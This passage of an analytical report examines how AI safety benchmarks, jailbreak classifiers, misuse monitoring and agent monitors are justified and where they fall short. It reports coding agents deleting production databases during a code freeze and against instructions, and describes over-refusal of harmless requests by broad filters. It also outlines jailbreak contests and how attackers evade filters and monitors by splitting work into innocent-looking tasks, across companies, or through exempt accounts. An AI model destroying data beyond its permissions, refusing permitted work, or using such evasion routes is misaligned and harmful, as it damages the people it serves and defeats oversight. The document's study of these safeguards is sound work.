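A more recent review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined what 210 safety benchmarks cover. Of these, 81 percent tested only for risks that researchers already understood, usually with prepared questions, and 68 percent used single exchanges with no follow-up. Only five dealt with well-documented machine learning failures that safety tests tend to ignore, such as those that occur when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. This problem is central to robustness research, much of which has apparently not carried over into safety testing.

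Another problem is that 79 percent of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail results, which are a poor measure of how much harm would follow. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of harmful request by how common that type is. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic content. Although these refusal rates are similar, the second kind of request is nearly three times as common. By this calculation, about 1 in 91,000 of all requests would be a self-harm request that the model fails to refuse, compared with 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxicity.

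This would make benchmarks more useful to a company, which wants to know how often its product will cause trouble. Yu and colleagues estimate that a medium-sized platform would face an expected legal liability of roughly $10,000 a year, based on a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 percent of attempts to make it reproduce copyrighted material.

Frequency alone would be a bad guide to catastrophic risk. If one request in ten million came from someone trying to make a nerve agent, it would hardly affect the total, even though a single success could kill thousands of people. Yu and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to account for severity too. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

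## How were jailbreak defences justified, and what was left out?

A filter meant to block dangerous questions about weapons has to find a handful of them among millions of harmless requests, so even a small error rate annoys many customers and gives the company a constant reason to loosen the filter. The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Since January 2025, Anthropic has published explanations of how several versions work, what their drawbacks are and why it uses them.

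### How written rules become a filter

Anthropic's researchers start with a constitution, here a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but block one for mustard gas. A Claude model then writes many invented requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and reword these to add variety, then train the classifiers on them. When Anthropic announced the method in February 2025, it explained that the training data also includes a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor, so that the classifiers don't learn to react to every mention of chemistry.

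Because the filter is trained on invented examples, the company doesn't have to wait for real attacks. It can also change what the filter blocks by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. This makes it equally easy to block a newly discovered danger or to stop blocking something customers complain about.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to read the user's request and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The second can stop the answer partway through. Later research replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the request.

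### What the filters cost

In the first large test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype, for a prize of up to $15,000. To win, they had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody did. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computation. Anthropic concluded that such a system might be safer but impractical to deploy.

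The researchers then built the lighter version, which added 23.7 percent to computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In their sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, few enough that chance could explain them. They also tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86 percent succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 percent with them.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the lighter version for a week. It withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end four participants had got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

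The prototype withstood its test and the cheaper version did not, but the tests were too different to show that protection was lost for the sake of the product. The cheaper version was tested in a public contest with fewer questions and more attackers, who learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have repaired them. Nobody knows how the prototype would have done under the contest's conditions.

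### Screening in two stages

A company can make a filter more accurate by using a larger model, but then it pays more for every request. The exchange classifier, for instance, needed about 50 percent more computation than the earlier pair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a way to avoid most of this extra computation. A lightweight classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more computation. Since the first classifier can't refuse a request by itself, it can raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

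Suppose the expensive classifier costs 3 cents per exchange and the cheap one 1 cent. (Real costs are much lower, but the ratio is about right.) Checking 1,000 exchanges with the expensive classifier costs $30. Checking all 1,000 with the cheap one and then the 100 most suspicious with the expensive one costs $13. The researchers saved more by using newer models and faster software, and their two-stage system cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier.

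In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the chatbot's internal computations and requires almost no extra compute. It passed about 5.5 percent of Anthropic's traffic to the second stage.

The researchers paid people to attack all four systems. They counted a jailbreak as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

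| | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 customer requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier pair of classifiers** | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| **Exchange classifier** | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| **Two stages** | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| **Two stages with a probe** | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from a year earlier, but when the researchers measured the earlier pair of classifiers themselves, they got 0.073 percent. On that comparison, refusals fell by only about a third. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two systems before it, so the researchers did not put reducing refusals above every other goal.

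Protection seems to have improved at the same time. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious flaw and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. At the earlier pair's rate they would have found three or four serious flaws, so the result is encouraging, though luck could explain some of it. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A clean result from such a programme therefore doesn't prove that a universal jailbreak is impossible.

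The evidence from this round of research is fairly reassuring. Anthropic wanted a cheaper filter and fewer refusals, and there is no sign that pursuing these goals weakened protection.

### Weapons risk as the stated reason

Anthropic first put the classifiers to regular use in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and explained the decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of requirements in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For deployment, it requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

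Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was this dangerous, though it had not established that it was. It wanted practice with the protections before they became essential, and it reserved the right to switch them off if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The company mentioned customers mainly as people it was trying not to inconvenience.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy the following February and wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", giving the classifiers as its example. The company had hoped the policy would work as a "forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for launching new models. It judged that the ASL-3 protections were feasible at a reasonable cost.

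Anthropic was reviewing its own policy while explaining changes to it, so it had some reason to find successes. The review is more believable because Anthropic did not invent this reason for the research afterwards. When it announced the research in February 2025, it already hoped that the classifiers would let it release models that had passed the weapons threshold. Anthropic also admits failures in the review, which adds to its credibility. For example, it had expected its thresholds to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, but found it very hard to tell whether a model had crossed one.

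If the account is accurate, Anthropic wrote a rule about catastrophic risk in 2023, its researchers built a weapons filter to satisfy it, and the company deployed the filter within two years, without needing customers to ask for it. That would count against the view that such a filter needs a product justification.

But the rule also gave the filter commercial value. Anthropic had promised not to release a sufficiently dangerous model without adequate safeguards, so it needed a working filter before it could earn money from such a model. Some optimists expect governments to create this kind of condition, but here a company imposed it on itself. An employee could have argued for the classifiers by saying that Opus 4 would be late without them. This product justification gives less reason to build a stripped-down filter, because the policy specifies what the filter has to withstand. The weakness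 is that Anthropic decides whether a filter meets the standard and can change the standard, as it changed some of its other commitments in 2026.

### Where the product shaped the filter

ASL-3 concerns four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote and said it was considering extending them to some of the others. A narrower filter has a commercial advantage, since chemists and nuclear engineers are customers too. There is also a good safety reason to begin with biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei calls it by far the most worrying area, because a biological attack could kill millions and is very hard to defend against.

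Starting with biology therefore seems sensible, but the omission of chemistry is harder to explain. Anthropic's public contest three months before Opus 4 came out was about chemical weapons, so its researchers clearly knew how to build a filter for them. Yet in June 2026 the company still described its existing classifiers as blocking a narrow selection of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic hasn't given a reason, and the model's training to refuse requests about chemical weapons offered some protection. The case shows that a company can leave chemical weapons out of a filter whose stated purpose is to prevent catastrophe.

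The standard also deliberately doesn't require the filter to block isolated facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although the classifiers often do. Experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would add most to the danger by helping someone through a long process with many opportunities to fail. A single fact that anyone can look up adds very little. ASL-3 also focuses mainly on attackers with modest resources, rather than state weapons programmes, which would be much harder to stop. Both limits reduce the burden on customers, but they follow from a reasonable view of where a chatbot makes the most difference.

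A vaccine laboratory may need the knowledge that the classifiers block, so Anthropic exempts some organisations with which it has an established relationship from the full filter. It checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. It also monitors how they use the exemption and can turn the filter back on.

These exemptions please valuable customers, and they probably also protect the filter, because vaccine researchers who couldn't work without them would press Anthropic to loosen the rules for everyone. But safety then depends on the vetting, which is hard for outsiders to test. They can attack a filter for a week and count how often they succeed, but they can't easily check whether a company would notice a dishonest employee at a respectable laboratory.

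Anthropic also aimed to reduce false refusals from the start. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, ten of them from people who want to build a weapon. A filter that refuses 0.38 percent of requests turns away 38,000, and one that refuses 0.05 percent turns away 5,000. Almost all the refused requests are innocent in both cases. If the second filter still catches all ten, the only difference is that it refuses 33,000 fewer innocent requests. Reducing refusals becomes a distortion if the company does it by letting a few of the ten through. You can't distinguish these cases from the number of refusals alone, which is why the tests with paid attackers matter so much.

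A filter that uses less computing power is just as effective if it catches the same things, and a company under pressure is less likely to remove one that uses very little.

### Amodei's worry about competitors

Amodei wrote that the classifiers make up close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He said they "cut into our margins", but that the company feels using them is right.

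As a chief executive, Amodei has some interest in emphasising a sacrifice, especially in an essay where he asks for new laws. Still, his statement suggests that Anthropic regards the classifiers as an alignment tax. He could instead have told readers that they win customers or prevent lawsuits.

The classifiers may since have come to need less computation. If the earlier pair added 23.7 percent to computation and the final system uses 3.5 percent as much computation as the pair, the final system should add less than 1 percent. This is a rough calculation, because the figures come from different models, and Amodei may have been describing an older version.

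Amodei's larger concern is that other companies will remove their classifiers to save money. Not all companies have classifiers, and Amodei points out that nothing requires those that do to keep them. The essay calls this a possible prisoner's dilemma. Amodei thinks that voluntary standards and outside evaluation may help, but that the problem may ultimately need government action, starting with transparency rules.

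Making filters cheaper reduces the temptation to drop them but doesn't remove it. A competitor that drops its filter may save only 1 percent of its computing costs, but it could also attract biologists who are tired of false refusals. That second advantage depends on how precise the filters are, not on how much computation they use.

OpenAI has a comparable system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is related to biology, and a second one that uses more compute examines those that are. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks instead. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as potentially dangerous in biology, also as a precaution.

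Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its 2023 policy, and it takes credit for encouraging them. It also says that some companies later built similar bioweapons classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have acted for their own reasons, since all three companies were building models with similar abilities and heard the same warnings. The stated reason at these companies was again the risk of weapons, and none of them seems to have waited for customers to ask for safeguards.

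### What customers buy when they choose a filter

Businesses can also buy filters for chatbots that run on someone else's model. These guardrail products show roughly what safeguards a product justification leads to by itself. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can also hide personal details and block topics that a business chooses, so a bank can stop its chatbot from giving investment advice. Llama Guard 3, which Meta gives away, does cover weapons of mass destruction, but as one of 14 categories that also include defamation and false claims about elections.

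Most of this is about avoiding embarrassment and legal trouble, as was the stripped-down filter that a profit-seeking company preferred in the earlier calculation. A bank could add nerve agents to its list of forbidden topics, but it has little reason to, because its customers hardly ever ask about them and people would probably blame the developer rather than the bank if something went wrong.

This doesn't prove that weapons were left out of these filters for commercial reasons. The bank may sensibly assume that the developer has already dealt with weapons, and cover only what is specific to its own business. That division of labour works as long as the developer keeps its filter, but someone who builds on a freely downloadable model may have no developer's filter to rely on.

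### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released a much more capable model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had new, far broader filters. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the filters lifted, available only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

When a filter on Fable detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the user got a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Each false alarm therefore did less harm to the user, and Anthropic could tolerate more of them. Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier refusal rates, because a session can contain many requests, but the new filters were clearly much more intrusive.

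The defences covered most biology requests. Anthropic was no longer certain that covering only a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, partly because it had become worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. They did better than specialised models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

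Commercial pressure unexpectedly favoured broader safeguards at first. Anthropic wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A filter that separates vaccine research from weapons research takes much longer to build than one that blocks nearly all biology. A company in a hurry will therefore choose the broad filter if it has already ruled out releasing the model without one. The pressure to narrow the filter comes later, once people are paying for the model.

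### What outside testers found

Anthropic had promised safeguards strong enough for general release. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity filter in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce a working exploit for one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that their report prompted the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended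 both models for everyone.

The models returned on 1 July with a classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Coding is among Anthropic's most valuable products, so this was a real drawback for the company, but a small one compared with losing the model altogether.

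It is less clear whether the new safeguards made anyone safer. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak technique had not exposed any ability unique to its most powerful models. If that is right, the company inconvenienced its customers mainly to satisfy a government. Redwood Research warns in its post that companies trying to satisfy a third party may spend their safety budget this way. Anthropic also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That is favourable evidence, but the public learned of it from the company being tested.

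### What Anthropic relaxed

Fable's caution about biology became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes one user complaining that it "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and others reporting that harmless requests had stopped their work partway through. Anthropic then relaxed its filters three times in about three months.

| | What changed | Effect Anthropic reported |
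|---|---|---|
| **August 2026** | New rules for the biology filter | About 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model |
| **Fable 5.1, September 2026** | Users could search for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer interruptions by the cybersecurity filter in a coding session |
| **Fable 5.2, November 2026** | Fewer blocks in both fields | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 |

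If these percentages applied to the same kinds of use, the biology filter would now intervene less than a tenth as often as at launch, and the cybersecurity filter about a sixth as often as before September.

Complaints may have hastened the narrowing of Anthropic's filters, but they can't be the whole cause. On the day Fable launched, Anthropic said the filters were stricter than ideal and that it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible.

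The August change is the easiest to defend. Some biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both medicine and weapons. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. At launch the filter blocked dangerous and dual-use requests, along with a wide safety margin of requests that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from internal and external experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research. People could now ask about their symptoms or laboratory results, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. The change mostly removed the safety margin, which should reduce protection only slightly if Anthropic correctly judged which requests belonged in it.

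Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the September change as a response to customer feedback and a reduction in false positives. But part of the reduction came from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously blocked. Blocking such a request counted as correct in August but as a false positive in September, because Anthropic had changed what it allowed.

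The company had good reasons to stop blocking vulnerability finding, since software developers have to find weaknesses before they can repair them. It still blocked the creation of exploits, the tools that turn a weakness into an attack. But finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, and the government thought that serious enough to justify export controls. Either the June filter was too broad or the September one is too narrow, and measuring how often a filter interrupts people doesn't show which.

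Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. For Fable 5.1, the company had commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security firm Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Such tests measure how hard it is to get something the filter forbids, but not whether it forbids the right things, so a filter can become narrower and pass them as easily as before. To find out whether these changes were distortions, outside experts would need to put the same set of dangerous and dual-use requests to each version and compare what got through.

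Anthropic reversed another safeguard much faster. At launch, it also limited how well Fable 5 helped with research on building frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes and criticises a passage in which the company worried about "accelerating other AI developers" who might not have comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic undid the hidden limits within 48 hours. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated two days after the launch, calls them an initial version, so another form of the safeguard may have replaced them.

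These limits would obviously have helped Anthropic commercially by slowing its competitors, which made the catastrophic-risk justification look suspicious. That commercial benefit did nothing for the customers who ran into the limits, and for them the safeguard was evidently a bad product.

### Selling the unfiltered version to vetted customers

The split continued in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Fable still blocks penetration testing and most biology research.

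Because the two versions use the same model, comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Some of that gap may be noise, but it resembles the performance tax that Leike described, and customers who compare scores can see it.

Tiered access extends the exemptions of 2025 to a whole product line. It lets Anthropic earn money from abilities it considers too dangerous for general sale, and it gives professionals an alternative to demanding a weaker filter for everybody. Anthropic could in principle keep Fable's filters strict indefinitely, but it has relaxed them while expanding access to Mythos.

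Access has also widened. Security teams can apply for advanced cybersecurity abilities on several of Anthropic's other models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they are fixed. This is safer than open access because the product limits what customers can ask the model to do.

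Vetting should work well against the lone amateur ASL-3 was meant to stop, who has no laboratory and no record of legitimate research. It is less obviously suited to the well-resourced attackers Anthropic mentioned when it broadened its filters in June 2026. A state weapons programme could set up a convincing company or recruit someone who already works at one, and would then not need a jailbreak.

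## How was misuse monitoring justified, and what does it miss?

A filter checks one exchange at a time, but someone building a weapon may ask hundreds of questions over several months, few of them alarming on their own. Misuse monitoring covers a longer period and can find people who have already got past the filter. It also catches spammers, fraudsters and competitors who copy the model, so an AI company has commercial reasons to pay for it.

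### How a monitoring system works

The company keeps a log of what each account asks and what the model answers. A program, often another AI model, reads the logs and flags suspicious conversations. Human reviewers read the flagged conversations and decide whether there is a real problem. If there is, the company can warn the user, suspend the account or contact the police. Engineers then use the confirmed cases to improve the filters.

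A company can flag only as many conversations as its reviewers have time to read. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and ten of them are with people who want to build a weapon. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 gives the reviewers about 10,000 to read each day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. If the company makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, the reviewers have about 100 to read, but the monitor may miss some of the ten conversations about weapons.

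When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained how this kind of review complements its real-time classifiers. A classifier has to check every exchange within moments, so it must be fast and use little computation. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards can take longer and use more computation, which makes it more accurate, but it can't stop an answer the user has already received. Anthropic uses the later review to estimate how often people get past the classifiers, to discover new jailbreaks and to measure false refusals. The last of these helps customers directly, so this part of a weapons safeguard also has a product use.

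Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks, depending on how serious the threat is. One technique is to have a model write many variations of the attack and then train a classifier on them. This works well against similar attacks but less well against different ones. Anthropic also works with firms that search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

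A delay of several days matters less for weapons than one might expect, because an attacker would probably need help over a long period, which gives even a weak monitor many chances to detect them. If the project takes 50 sessions and the monitor has a 5 percent chance of detecting each one, it has a 92 percent chance of detecting at least one. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the chances are independent, when a disguise that works in the first session will probably work in the next.

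### The reasons developers give

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published threat reports about misuse of their models, mostly describing crime and espionage. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing a client's security. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams and covert influence campaigns. Google found in January 2025 that state-backed hackers were mainly using Gemini to work faster and had not gained new abilities from it.

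These reports are good evidence that monitoring finds real misuse, including patterns like the Chinese case that a filter looking at single requests would miss. They reveal little about how much monitoring misses, because a company can only report what it found and chooses which cases to publish. A threat report also advertises the company's vigilance to the businesses and governments that buy from it.

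Weapons are another stated reason for monitoring. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that monitoring its traffic would help it judge how dangerous its models are, for example by improving its estimates of how many people might try to misuse them and how long they would need access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring and account enforcement after launch among the model's safety and security measures.

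A narrower reason for monitoring is a US law that requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it. A company therefore needs a way to handle reports, but it could comply without building a monitor for nerve-agent misuse.

Developers also want to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation threatens the developer's revenue and can raise catastrophic risk if the copy has no safeguards. But a monitor for distillation flags accounts that send huge numbers of fairly ordinary requests. Someone planning a biological attack might send a small number of unusual ones, so this kind of monitor has low transfer.

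### OpenAI's identity check

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. A representative had to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were breaking its rules, and that the check would "mitigate unsafe use of AI". Business Standard (2025) suggested the check might also prevent theft of intellectual property. Bloomberg had reported earlier that year that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had taken large amounts of data through the API, possibly to train its own models. The timing is consistent with Business Standard's suggestion, but that suggestion is a journalist's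 inference, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't confirm it.

The ID check is well suited to preventing copying, because a copier who wants to spread millions of requests over many accounts needs a new ID for each organisation. It also makes it harder for a banned spammer to return. It does less against a first-time attacker, who may need only one account and has a valid passport. Having to give a name might deter that person, and it would help the police afterwards. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) and warned that it could create a false sense of security.

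OpenAI has since expanded its use of verification. Its current help page, *API Organization Verification*, describes a separate business check that may include a search of registration and tax records and a screening for compliance or other risks. Advertisers have to pass this check but don't need to show personal ID. Failing can stop an organisation from getting new models and features, but it keeps whatever access it already had.

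Product reasons probably help this safeguard last. If the advertising team, the fraud team and the people protecting the company's models all depend on the verification system, OpenAI is unlikely to shut it down just because one of them loses interest. But the help page gives no reasons for the checks, and outsiders can't tell whether the risk screening would flag, say, a newly registered biotechnology company with no laboratory.

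### What customers' interests leave out

Anthropic says its monitoring is "subject to retention and privacy constraints". Businesses send AI companies source code, medical records and legal documents, and they don't want the companies to keep copies. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept API logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let some business customers arrange to have no logs kept.

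Deleting logs after 30 days stops reviewers from searching older conversations for misuse they have only just learned to recognize. If they discover a new jailbreak in June, they can't find out who used it in March. Deletion doesn't affect a monitor that reads each conversation the same evening. A company that keeps no logs loses the slower, more accurate review and depends on what it can detect in real time.

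| Limit on monitoring | Why customers want it | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **The company deletes logs after a few weeks** | A leak would expose less | The early stages of a long weapons project |
| **The company keeps no logs for some businesses** | They handle confidential records | An employee who misuses the firm's account |
| **Vetted laboratories are exempt from some filters** | Their research needs the blocked knowledge | A dishonest scientist whose requests look like those of colleagues |
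| **Customers run a downloaded model themselves** | They keep full control of their data | Everything, because the developer sees no requests |

Laboratories exempt from filters could be the most serious gap in protection against biological weapons, because their staff have the skills and equipment that most attackers lack. Anthropic monitors the customers it exempts, but an exempt laboratory with no logs would be neither filtered nor monitored. Reviewing logs is also difficult, because much of the legitimate work at a vaccine laboratory would look alarming anywhere else.

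An attacker could also split a project between several AI companies, using one for the biology, another for the equipment and a third for the delivery system. Each company would see only a fragment. A remedy would involve competitors sharing information about their users, which customers have no reason to ask for.

Not retaining logs for business customers looks like a distortion, though it may sacrifice little protection. An attacker would first have to get inside a suitable company, and real-time filters can still apply there. No public evidence shows how often anyone has used a business account for something dangerous, and nobody is likely to discover such use on accounts without logs.

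Privacy limits also have a justification unrelated to sales. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a permanent record would be useful to criminals and to governments that persecute their opponents. Strict monitoring might also drive some customers to downloadable models, which have no monitoring. A company that deletes its logs but keeps its filters could conceivably prevent more harm than one that keeps everything and loses those customers.

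### Why customers pay to monitor AI agents

Misuse monitoring protects the public from a company's customers, so customers have little reason to ask for it. They have a much better reason to monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks with limited supervision), because an agent can damage the business that uses it.

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund.

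Something similar happened the following April to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds, as Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) reported. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6 and also deleted the backups, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The outage lasted 30 hours.

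Nine seconds is too short for anyone to review a log, so a customer who fears this kind of accident needs a monitor that can block an action before it happens. But there are other ways to prevent it. Replit announced that it would separate development databases from those used by real customers and make lost data easier to restore, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025). These fixes are sensible, and limits on access would also restrict what a misaligned agent could destroy, but they would not reveal that an agent was misleading the people it worked for.

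### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research, the group led by Hobbhahn, now sells monitors for such agents. When it started as a nonprofit in 2023, it was already considering becoming a for-profit company with a public mission. *Announcing Apollo Research* named audits and interpretability tools as possible sources of income, but raised the concern that selling them could create the wrong incentives.

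Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. One reason it gave was growing demand for its safety research and testing, which it said a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. It raised money from investors and set up a product team separate from its researchers. To protect its mission, it reserved the third board seat, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo. Independent directors would hold a third of the seats at either size, so the other directors could outvote them unless the independent directors have further powers. Apollo says it is still working on additional protections.

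Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced the product, Watcher, in February and presents it as a way to avoid trading productivity against safety, because nobody can check every action of hundreds of agents by hand. At launch, Apollo said Watcher could detect more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception. A security team could use it to search old logs for recurring problems, or a programmer could use it to watch several agents live and step in when it flagged something.

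Customers can run the monitor on their own computers, which keeps their logs under their control. This probably helps sales, but it hinders safety research, because Apollo learns much less about real failures from a customer that keeps all its logs private.

Apollo describes Watcher differently to customers and recruits. The current product page, *AI Agent Monitoring*, says Watcher can block risky actions, such as an unrequested change to a live system, and catch agents that gain extra permissions or send data to the wrong place. It doesn't mention deception. *Apollo Research is hiring*, a recruitment post for people interested in reducing catastrophic risks and other global problems, says Watcher addresses both immediate and future failures, including deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the difference suggests that Apollo expects customers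 to care most about accidents and security, and recruits to care about misaligned AI.

The business appears to be growing. Apollo Research says on its website that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word). This figure comes from the company's own marketing, and it measures how much text the monitor processes, not how many serious failures it catches. Still, it suggests that commercial demand has spread a form of AI oversight much further than a small nonprofit could have alone.

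Large developers have built monitors into their coding agents too. Anthropic's auto mode decides whether to allow or block a Claude Code agent's next action, and OpenAI has Codex auto-review. Apollo's staff tried to get past both in 2026 and found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's, which Apollo and OpenAI are working to fix. In this case, a commercial feature led a developer to let outside specialists attack one of its safeguards, which is useful even if the feature exists mainly for convenience.

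### Would these monitors catch deliberate deception?

Apollo's own tests show how much easier it is to study everyday failures. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as monitors on real coding sessions, after an AI model had inserted a failure into each session. There were five kinds of failure: exposed passwords, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions and a broad group of other security problems. The monitors rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 10.

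Nearly all the monitors were better at rating deletions than most other failures, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most of them to rate. Deliberate deception was not one of the five categories. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had the highest severity, because it is hard to insert a believable catastrophe into an ordinary coding session. The test therefore provides very little information about the worst failures, though it provides a lot about the ones customers complain about.

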